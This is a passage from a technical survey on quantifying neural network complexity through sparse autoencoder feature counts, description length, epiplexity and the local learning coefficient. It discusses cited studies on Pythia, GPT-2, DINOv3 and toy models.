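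Most dictionary entries from the random copies responded to one token or a few, whereas entries from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. This suggests that the trained models' later layers contain more abstract features.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the scores may be good because the text itself consists of sparse features in superposition, which a random layer passes on. If an activation is h = Wx, where x is a sparse list of features, then multiplying it by any matrix A gives Ah = (AW)x, which has the same features in different directions. An SAE may therefore recover real features from an untrained network, but they would be features of the text. In other toy experiments, random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

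Heap and colleagues compared scores, not feature counts, so their results don't show that F would be the same for trained and random networks. They also don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. But thousands of readable dictionary entries are not enough to show that training produced thousands of features. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, which would make sense for counts too.

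### Random seeds and fixed settings

Two SAEs can also disagree when they have the same size and the same training data. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 entries on one layer of Pythia-70M. For each value of k they trained three, which differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an entry as stable if both of the other dictionaries had an entry pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The results after a billion tokens of training were:

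| k | Entries that fired at least 100 times | Stable entries |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Both columns are shares of the whole dictionary. In the same layer, nearly 8,000 entries fired regularly at k = 64, but only about 1,750 did at k = 256. Inactive entries don't fully explain the low stability at k = 256, because only about 16% of the entries that fired were stable. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, in which SAEs trained with different seeds on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared only about 30% of their features.

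The matches seem to be real, since the median correlation between the activations of matched entries was 0.90 at both k = 64 and k = 128. Longer training increased stability. Of the entries that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable at k = 64, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. However, every SAE saw the data in the same order, which probably makes the entries easier to match, so stability could be lower when the order varies.

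Bereska and colleagues accept that absolute counts depend on the SAE, but argue that comparisons remain valid if every network gets the same SAE settings. They rely on such comparisons when they use F to follow a network through grokking. The work on stability doesn't refute this, because it measures which dictionary entries recur, not whether F changes, and two dictionaries with different entries can give the same F. For the comparisons to be reliable, F has to vary less between seeds than between the networks being compared. To check this, researchers have to train several SAEs per network and report the spread in F, as Bereska and colleagues did in some of their experiments with three to five SAEs each.

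The results for different values of k are a bigger concern. If a value of k suits one network but leaves most entries inactive in another, a difference in counts may come from a badly trained SAE. Lim and colleagues' other results are reassuring. With k = 64 and dictionaries 16 times the layer width, between 92% and 97% of entries fired regularly in each of the four networks they tested, which were three sizes of Pythia and GPT-2 small.

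For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, identical settings can still have different effects on two networks. If one network's activations are c times larger, the squared error grows by a factor of c² but the penalty grows only by c, so a given λ has the effect of λ/c. When c is 10, a λ of 0.1 works like a λ of 0.01. In Bereska and colleagues' bit-counting task, the feature count levelled off at 0.1 but kept growing at 0.01. Larger activations needn't change what the network computes, because smaller weights in the next layer can cancel them exactly. Rescaling all activations to the same average length before training the SAE avoids the problem. Rotating the activations doesn't affect the count, since the dictionary can rotate with them without changing the error or the penalty.

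### How many features can a layer compute with?

An SAE finds features that are present in the activations, whether or not the network computes anything with them. A layer can store m features with a number of neurons proportional to log m, as long as few features are on at once, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing with the features takes many more neurons than storing them.

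Adler and Shavit's argument is easiest to follow for a layer that must output its m input features in a new order. Each of the m! possible orders needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m can grow no faster than n²/log n. The same limit applies when each output feature is the logical AND of two input features. It also holds, up to a constant, if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network for the AND problem that comes close to the limit when only a few input features are on at once.

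For 512 neurons, n²/log₂ n is about 29,000, the same order of magnitude as the 21,000 entries that fired in Pythia-70M. But the theorem leaves out constant factors that could make the limit much higher or lower, and the SAE count may include many features that the layer passes on without computing. The limit also applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every task of a given kind, so a single task with a regular pattern could need fewer weights. The small network trained on the AND problem in *Compressed Computation* (2025) doesn't come near the limit, but it had more parameters than it needed because the experiment restricted only the number of neurons.

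A large dictionary also doesn't mean that each activation carries a lot of information. In *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits one must store about an input to tell later whether any given feature was on. For each feature, the answer may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. They prove that a number of bits proportional to d\* log(1/ε) is enough. Here d\* is the size of the largest group of features that can occur in every combination of on and off. If at most k entries of a dictionary can be on at once, d\* = k, however large the dictionary is.

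A simpler argument shows why for a dictionary. If at most k entries fire on each input, the firing rates of all the entries add up to at most k, so at most k/ε entries can fire on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Guessing "off" for any other entry is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so nothing needs to be stored about it. With k = 32 and ε = 1%, this leaves at most 3,200 entries, and about 255 bits are enough to record which of them are on, whether the dictionary has ten thousand entries or ten million. However, the stored bits may contain no information about features that occur on fewer than 1% of inputs, and most features in a large dictionary are that rare.

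The general bound also requires a strict cap on how many features can be on at once, not just features that are each rarely on. In the toy network, each feature is on only 10% of the time, but all five can be on at once, so d\* is 5. Hu and colleagues' bound covers only which features are on, but rebuilding an activation also requires their strengths and the dictionary.

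## How many bits does it take to describe a representation?

A larger dictionary usually lets a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describe each activation with fewer active entries. Counting features gives no way to weigh dictionary size against the number of active entries, but description length measures both in bits. It is the number of bits a sender must transmit so that a receiver who knows the code can reconstruct the data.

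### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one such string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

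Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. The constant is the same for every string, but it can be larger than the whole description of a small object such as the toy network.

No program can compute K for every string. If one existed, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some huge number N. Writing down N takes far fewer than N bits, so the second program can be shorter than N bits. It would then print a string that no program of its length can print, a contradiction. Trying all the shorter programs in turn doesn't work either, because some never stop and no general test identifies them.

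Finding a short program proves that K is no larger than the program's length. Proving that K is large is much harder. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system has a limit above which it can't prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models hold terabytes. Researchers therefore settle for upper bounds, as DeMoss and colleagues did with compressed files.

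### Two codes that can be computed

A two-part code first describes a model H of the data, then describes the data x with the model's help:

L(x) = L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H)

The second term is small when the model gives the data a high probability P. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

Suppose 90 of 100 coin flips are heads. Sending one bit per flip takes 100 bits. The sender can instead start by stating the probability of heads as 0.9, chosen from the eleven values 0, 0.1, ..., 1, which takes 3.5 bits. The flips then take 46.9 bits, for a total of 50.4. Stating the probability to three decimal places would take 10 bits and bring the total to 56.9, because the extra precision doesn't shorten the encoding of the flips.

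In a prequential code, the sender and receiver start with the same learning rule, use it to predict each item, and update their prediction after seeing the item, so the model needs no separate description. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives a rule for coins that predicts heads with probability (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1) after m flips, of which m₁ were heads. The first flip takes 1 bit. If the sequence opens with three heads, the second takes 0.42 bits and the third 0.26. All 100 flips take 50.6 bits, almost the same as with the two-part code.

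For a neural network, the learning rule is the training procedure. The network predicts each new batch of data before training on it, and the loss on that batch gives the number of bits needed to encode it. The receiver repeats the same training, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights.

### Activations, weights, labels or mechanisms

These codes can describe several things in a trained network, and a high figure means something different for each.

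The description length of a layer's activations is the number of bits per input that a receiver needs to rebuild them to within some tolerance. A high value means the activations vary in ways that the code used to describe them doesn't capture.

The description length of a network's weights is the information needed to specify the network. Counting the bits used to store every weight overstates it. The toy network's fifteen parameters take 120 bits at 8 bits each, but a formula can generate its five directions, which are spaced 72 degrees apart. For large networks, Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in the weights from the training run. They take the prequential code length of the training data and subtract the code length of the same data under the final network. On a graph of loss against training data, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level. The estimate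 is zero for an untrained network, even though its random weights would barely compress as a file.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations. Researchers usually use a probe's accuracy to judge whether the layer encodes the property, but a probe can also become accurate by memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) therefore measured the description length of the labels, which is the number of bits needed to send them to a receiver who already has the activations, including the bits for the probe itself.

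They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 950,000 words labeled with 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 267,000 bits to describe, while the real ones took 163,000. The method also removed neurons the probe didn't need, leaving 33 and 49 in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

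A short code here means that the property is easy to read from the activations. The representation as a whole could still be complex, because the same layer may encode thousands of other properties.

Parameter decomposition aims for a short description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network's weights as a sum of components and train the components to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed to reproduce the output on any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means matrices of low rank. To enforce the second condition, the method estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the most important ones and penalises any resulting change. It minimises the number and rank of active components as stand-ins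 for bits, so it doesn't give a description length directly.

Braun and colleagues tried this on a trained network with five features and two neurons. The method found one component per feature. Each component pointed in almost exactly the same direction as its feature (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but was about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisations could have found at most two components, because the weight matrix has rank two. Training was brittle on such a small network and worked only after a special adjustment, but it worked better with 40 features and ten neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues have since extended the approach from toy models to language models. Their version also checks that the network's output is preserved when an adversary chooses which supposedly unused components to remove.

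### Sparse dictionaries as compression

Five feature values can take fewer bits to send than two neuron values. In the toy network, sending both neurons at 8 bits each costs 16 bits per input. The sender can instead say which features are on and give their values. Saying whether one feature is on costs

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.47 bits

on average, or 2.35 bits for all five. Half a feature is on at a time on average, so the values cost another 4 bits, and the total is 6.35. The receiver also needs the dictionary, whose five directions have two coordinates each and take 80 bits. Each input saves 9.65 bits, so the dictionary has paid for itself after nine inputs.

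*BitSparse* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how far the activations of ReLU layers can be compressed, and proves that correlations between entries can only reduce the number of bits needed. The saving depends on sparsity. If each toy feature were on more than about 29% of the time, sending the two neurons would take fewer bits.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this reasoning to SAEs. If L0 entries out of a dictionary of D are active on an input, and each active value takes B bits, the description length is at most about

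L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to name one entry. For an existing SAE on GPT-2, with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 neurons directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. The formula then gives about 2,006 bits, nearly all for naming the entry. (The paper prints 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because its reconstruction misses 7% of the variance and the formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

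A short code can still be unreadable, as a zip file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each feature without knowing which others are active, so that several features can be explained together by combining their separate explanations. They call this independent additivity. Without it, someone reading a dictionary of 25,000 features might have to consider over 300 million pairs. An SAE meets the condition in principle because it rebuilds an activation by adding up separate directions.

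Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea by training SAEs of different widths and sparsities on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared only SAEs with the same reconstruction error, 0.0150. Storing each active value in about 5 bits changed this error by only 0.0001. In wide dictionaries with few active entries, the features looked like whole digits, and identifying the active entries took many bits. In narrow dictionaries with many active entries, the features were small fragments, and the values took up most of the code. The shortest code came from between these extremes, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

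The shortest code isn't always the sparsest. Suppose two features, A and B, are each on for 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary with one entry per feature has 0.2 entries active on average and takes 0.938 bits per input, ignoring the features' values. A dictionary with three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both", has only 0.19 active on average but takes 0.954 bits. Minimizing the number of active entries always favors the three-entry dictionary, whereas minimizing description length favors it only if A and B occur together often enough. For example, if each feature is still on for 10% of inputs but they are on together for 8%, the three-entry dictionary takes 0.685 bits, while the two-entry dictionary still takes 0.938.

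Sparsity also ranks codes wrongly when categories are nested. If 20% of inputs are animals and half of those are birds, separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.938 bits. A code that records whether there is an animal, and only if so whether it is a bird, takes 0.922 bits, even though it has more active entries.

Minimising description length can still favour merged features. In the earlier example with 100 colours and 100 shapes, coding each entry separately takes 16.2 bits per input with 200 entries and 14.7 bits with 10,000 combined ones. The larger dictionary is fifty times as long, but with enough data, describing it adds a negligible number of bits per input. The combined dictionary gives a shorter code only because the entries are coded separately, since a code that used the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape would take 13.3 bits with either dictionary.

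### Blocks of directions

An ordinary SAE needs many dictionary entries to cover a circle, but two directions span the plane that contains it. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups dictionary directions into blocks that switch on and off together. Within an active block, the activation can take any combination of the block's directions. With a block size of one, the method is close to an ordinary SAE.

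Naming active blocks of directions takes fewer bits than naming each active direction separately. Specifying which 32 of 32,768 directions are active takes about 362 bits, while specifying which 8 of 8,192 four-direction blocks are active takes about 89. Larger blocks also leave less of the activation unexplained, but each active block then has more values to send, so the best block size has to be found by experiment.

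Fel and colleagues trained 288 configurations on the final layer of DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels. They used three types of block dictionary, block sizes from 1 to 32, between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks. Their description length for one activation is

log₂ C(G, k) + L(values) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the k active blocks out of G, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. The residual is the part of the activation that the blocks fail to reconstruct, and N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. The middle two terms are estimated by counting ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits for each relevant direction, where σ² is the variance measured along that direction and δ is the tolerated error. For the values, this count is multiplied by how often the block fires. Including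 the residual makes the comparison fair, because a poor dictionary needs more bits to describe what it missed.

To choose the tolerance, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse as long as the rounded activations kept 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed 90%.

At the 80% level, dictionaries with perpendicular directions within each block gave the shortest code with blocks of two to four directions. A less constrained type did best with one to three, so an ordinary SAE, which has one direction per block, was sometimes as good as any larger block size. The best size tended to fall as the dictionary grew. Because the differences near the minimum were small, Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of moderate blocks more than any exact size. A separate measurement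 supports that advantage, since blocks with 16 directions available used only about three on average.

### Separating structure from noise

An obvious objection to description length as a measure of complexity is that random noise has the longest code, even though there is nothing in it to understand. If a layer's activations contained a lot of noise, their description would be longer even if the network computed nothing more.

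Finzi and colleagues answer this by splitting a two-part code into its parts. They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the program P\* with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the possible data. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. For coin flips, the best program just gives every sequence the same probability, so epiplexity is near zero and entropy is high. For alternating zeros and ones, both are low.

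The time limit matters because some simple processes produce data that look random. A pseudorandom generator can turn a short key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the key are enough to reproduce it, but its time-bounded entropy is nearly maximal and its epiplexity is close to zero.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the split with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates, using three rules that are about equally short to write down. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, which gave high entropy and almost no epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54,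 which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

Estimating epiplexity requires finding the network and training set that give the shortest total code within a computing budget, then measuring the information in that network's weights. The area under the loss curve gives a quick estimate of this information, but not a rigorous bound. It also assumes that the network keeps seeing new data, so it doesn't suit a network that memorises a small dataset over many passes. A more rigorous method, typically two to ten times slower, trains the network on examples generated by a second network, and the code length depends on how far their predictions differ. The quick estimate is usually several times larger than the rigorous one, though the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

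Epiplexity is a property of data and an observer, not of a network's activations. One could treat a layer's activations as the data and measure how much structure another network can learn from them, but the experiments with automata don't do this.

### How much depends on the code and the precision?

The absolute figures vary a lot with the code and the number of bits per value, both of which researchers choose. With 4 bits per value instead of 8, describing the toy network's features takes 4.35 bits per input and describing its neurons takes 8. With 16 bits per value, the figures are 10.35 and 32. The features take fewer bits at all three settings, and the saving makes up for the bits needed to describe their dictionary after 8 to 11 inputs. The order reverses only at very low precision. With 1 bit per value, the features take 2.85 bits per input and the neurons take 2.

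In theory, the choice of code should matter little for sufficiently regular models. Grünwald and Roos show that, with k parameters and n data points, the two-part, prequential and several other codes all need about (k/2) log₂ n bits more than the code length under the best-fitting parameters, plus a constant that doesn't grow with n. For the coin, the first term is 3.3 bits, close to the 3.5 and 3.7 that the two codes added. Neural networks aren't regular in this sense, and for them a related theorem replaces k/2 with the local learning coefficient (LLC).

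The experiments with probes suggest that comparisons can still hold when the code changes. Voita and Titov repeated their experiments with a prequential code and got 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones, compared with 163,000 and 267,000 with the two-part code. Across ten probe settings at the lowest layer, the real tags always had the shorter code, while accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten. But they cite Blier and Ollivier, who found that the same kind of two-part code compressed images far worse than a prequential one. Agreement between codes therefore has to be checked in each new setting.

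Precision is easier to specify. Ayonrinde and colleagues first fix the error they will tolerate, then use the fewest bits per value that keep the error within it. This still requires choosing a tolerance. If it is a fixed error in the activations, multiplying a neuron's output by ten adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the number needed to send that output, even if smaller outgoing weights cancel the change exactly. Their procedure also allows a tolerance based on how much the network's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation, which such a rescaling doesn't affect.

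## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The number of bits needed to specify a network's weights depends on how precisely they must be set. If many nearby settings give almost the same loss, a rough specification is enough. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the required precision rises as we demand a loss closer to the minimum. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which deals with statistical models where many weight settings compute the same function.

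### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose training has ended at weights w\*, a minimum of the loss L. We choose a small tolerance ε and collect all nearby weight settings w whose excess loss, L(w) − L(w\*), is below ε. These settings fill some volume V(ε) in the space of weights. As ε approaches zero, the volume follows a law of the form

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the LLC. (It has nothing to do with the eigenvalues or the sparsity penalty that share the letter.)

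For a single weight w with loss w², the values that keep the loss within a tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second weight needs only a tenth of the precision. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0 to the LLC.

The exponents add when each weight contributes a separate term to the loss, so the LLC is d/2 if the loss curves upward quadratically in all d directions, as classical statistics assumes. Degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without changing the loss, lowers the LLC. The logarithm appears when degenerate directions cross. For the loss w₁²w₂² with both weights between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε), which gives an LLC of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2.

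Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ (ignoring the logarithmic factor), so the LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to pick out the smaller set.

The LLC captures more than the effective number of parameters, which depends only on curvature. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so a curvature-based count gives that weight 0, while the LLC gives it 1/4. Lau and colleagues also prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't change the LLC. Rescaling a neuron therefore leaves the LLC the same, though it can badly distort a participation ratio.

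### The pentagon's spare direction

The five-feature toy network has fifteen parameters, so its LLC would be 7.5 if the loss constrained all of them quadratically. Because the pentagon can rotate without changing the loss, the LLC at a minimum is at most 7, and any further degeneracy would reduce it.

Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied a toy model of superposition in 2023. According to Lau and colleagues, Chen's team tracked the loss and the LLC through training, using both estimated and theoretical values, and found that the loss falls in steps while the LLC rises in steps.

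Singular learning theory explains such steps for Bayesian learning, in which one updates a probability distribution over all weight settings as data arrive. With n examples, the region around a minimum is favoured according to how small

nL(w\*) + λ ln n

is. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 3, and another has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 7. The first wins until 0.01n exceeds 4 ln n, at about 3,230 examples, and after that the second does. More data thus make it worthwhile to use a more complex solution. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, however, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory isn't exact for it. That networks trained by gradient descent show similar steps is an observation, not a theorem.

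### Estimating the exponent by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weight settings near w\* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples. The first term favours low loss and the second keeps the samples close to w\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w\*))

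This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the density of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this density by exp(−nβε) gives a distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ recovers λ.

To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w\* and repeatedly takes the step

Δw = (η/2)[−nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + random noise

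The gradient, computed on a small batch of data, moves the weights towards lower loss, the middle term pulls them back towards w\*, and the noise, with variance η, moves them randomly. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

The result depends on the product of the sample size n and the inverse temperature β, because the samples have a typical excess loss of λ/(nβ). A larger product keeps the samples closer to the minimum of the loss. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/ln n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples.

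The localisation strength γ should be large enough to keep the samples from drifting to a different solution, but if it is too large, the estimate mostly reflects the pull towards w\*. For the loss w², the estimate is nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is close to the correct value of 1/2 when γ is much smaller than nβ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, settings researchers have used for language models, the estimate is only 0.08.

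More generally, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) show in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that for a quadratic loss, the estimate is exactly half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with the curvature threshold α equal to γ/(nβ). So although the LLC is defined by more than curvature, its estimate may reflect little besides curvature.

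### Networks with a known answer

The exact LLC is known for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. A single layer could compute the same function, but with several layers, a change in one can cancel a change in another, so the loss is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

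The comparison was slightly loose because its formula gives the smallest LLC among all the optimal weight settings of a network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that this is only a lower bound for the randomly generated settings in the test. They built a benchmark in which the LLC of each setting is known exactly, and ran five sampling methods on it. The networks had up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate settings, but only about 10,000 for more typical ones, whose exact LLCs take a lot of computation to find.

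Every method got close to the right average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The best method, a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Its errors were also easier to notice, because a step size that was too large produced absurd values instead of plausible wrong ones. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate weight settings but was accurate at typical ones, where the adaptive methods overestimated it.

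These results are unproven. Existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates that assumption whenever the network has more than one layer.

Mathematicians are slowly finding more exact values and bounds for the LLC. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the LLC for any polynomial in two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function.

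For example, take a network with one input, seven hidden neurons, one output and no biases, whose activation function is swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU. All fourteen weights are set to zero, and the correct output is always zero. To find the bound, add the exponents in swish's series expansion (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on) until the sum reaches seven, the number of incoming weights. This takes three exponents, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The LLC is at most half that count, or 1.5, compared with 7 for a regular model with fourteen weights. For networks with one input, the bound matches previously known values, but with two or more inputs it can be too high.

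The true LLCs of ordinary nonlinear networks are unknown, so the estimates can only be checked indirectly, by comparing them with one another. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This is the pattern expected from a measure of complexity.

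### A code length for singular models

For singular models, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a counterpart of the (k/2) log₂ n bits that standard codes add for a regular model. They measure the excess over a code based on the true distribution of the data, and show that there is a two-part code with an excess length of

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

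plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. Here λ is the learning coefficient of the true distribution, the lowest LLC among the weight settings that reproduce it.

The sender and receiver first agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every distribution the model can represent is within ε of one on the list. They give each listed distribution a codeword whose length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume of weight space to the volume of weights that produce a distribution within ε of the listed one. A solution that occupies a lot of weight space therefore has a short codeword. The volume law implies that the codeword's length grows like λ log(1/ε).

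A finer list describes the data better but needs longer codewords. The best tolerance for n examples is about 1/n, because n examples aren't enough to distinguish distributions more finely than that, and substituting it gives λ log n. For a million examples, lowering λ from 7.5 to 7 saves about ten bits. The proof assumes the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly. Neither holds for a language model trained on text, although treating each long chunk of text as one example makes the independence assumption more reasonable.

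A less formal argument connects the LLC with rounding. Suppose we store each of d weights on a grid with spacing h. Each grid cell has volume hᵈ, and we want it to fit into the region where the excess loss is below ε. Comparing volumes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, gives

hᵈ = ε^λ, so h = ε^(λ/d)

The number of grid intervals per weight is proportional to 1/h, so the number of bits per weight is

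b = log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

For a regular model this is half of log₂(1/ε), and degeneracy reduces it.

A cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. Ji and colleagues illustrate degeneracy with the loss (u + v)², whose low-loss region is a diagonal strip and whose LLC is 1/2. At ε = 0.0001 the strip is about 0.014 wide, but the formula gives a grid spacing of 0.1, so most of a cell would lie outside the strip. The formula can therefore overestimate the compression that ordinary rounding achieves, because rounding each weight separately produces cells that don't line up with a diagonal strip.

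### Rounding the weights of Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection between the LLC and compressibility on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They limited the weights to a range chosen to keep the loss low, rounded them to an evenly spaced grid, and found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. A model that needs more intervals is harder to compress. They plotted the number of intervals against the estimated LLC.

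Over a large part of training, the points for each model lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98. But the fits exclude some of the plotted checkpoints. The study also left out all checkpoints after step 90,000 because training seemed to have become unstable, and dropped the step-90,000 checkpoints of two small models because the rounding procedure failed on them.

The LLC and the number of intervals both rise during training. Plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives curves of a similar shape, so the fit could partly reflect this shared growth. A stronger test would compare models with different LLCs at the same point in training.

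The straight line also doesn't confirm the formula for bits per weight. Under the formula, the logarithm of the number of intervals should be linear in the LLC, but the reported fit is to the number itself, though the two can look alike over a narrow range. The sizes don't match either. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of weights. An LLC of 300 in the largest model, with ε = 0.5, would give 0.00000004 bits per weight. The formula applies as ε approaches zero and leaves out a constant, so we can't expect it to hold at such a large tolerance.

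Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic for large networks and suspect a gap between the estimates and the true LLCs. They sampled with nβ = 30 and γ = 300 because the theoretically justified temperature was too unstable. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled models had an average excess loss of 3.3. That is more than six times the tolerance used for rounding, so the samples came from well outside the region that the rounding experiment examined.

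Other ways of damaging the weights gave mixed support. Models with a higher estimated LLC mostly tolerated less compression by low-rank matrices, though in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relationship flattened late in training. They also mostly tolerated less random noise when it was proportional to each weight, but the pattern was less clear with noise of a fixed size. Together, the experiments suggest that the estimates follow something related to compressibility within one model's training, but the experiments don't validate the estimated values themselves.

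### One component, or one kind of input

An LLC for a whole network doesn't show where the complexity is. George Wang and colleagues therefore introduced refined LLCs in 2024. One version varies the weights of a single component and holds the rest fixed. Another measures the loss on a chosen kind of data.

In the toy network, the LLC is at most 2.5 if only the five biases can vary. If only the ten shared weights can vary, it is at most 4.5, because rotating all five feature directions together still doesn't change the loss. Now suppose we measure the loss only on inputs where the fifth feature is off, and the fifth bias is low enough to keep the fifth output at zero. Small changes to that bias and to the two weights of the fifth direction then don't affect the loss, so the bound for the whole network falls from 7 to 5.5.

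Ji and colleagues asked whether the components that a task constrains most are also the ones that carry it out. They tested Pythia-1B on predicting the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. By removing and restoring components, they identified a circuit of 26 among the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. They then measured the geometry of all 144 at 154 points in training. Their loss was the divergence from the current model's own predictions, which makes the current weights an exact minimum.

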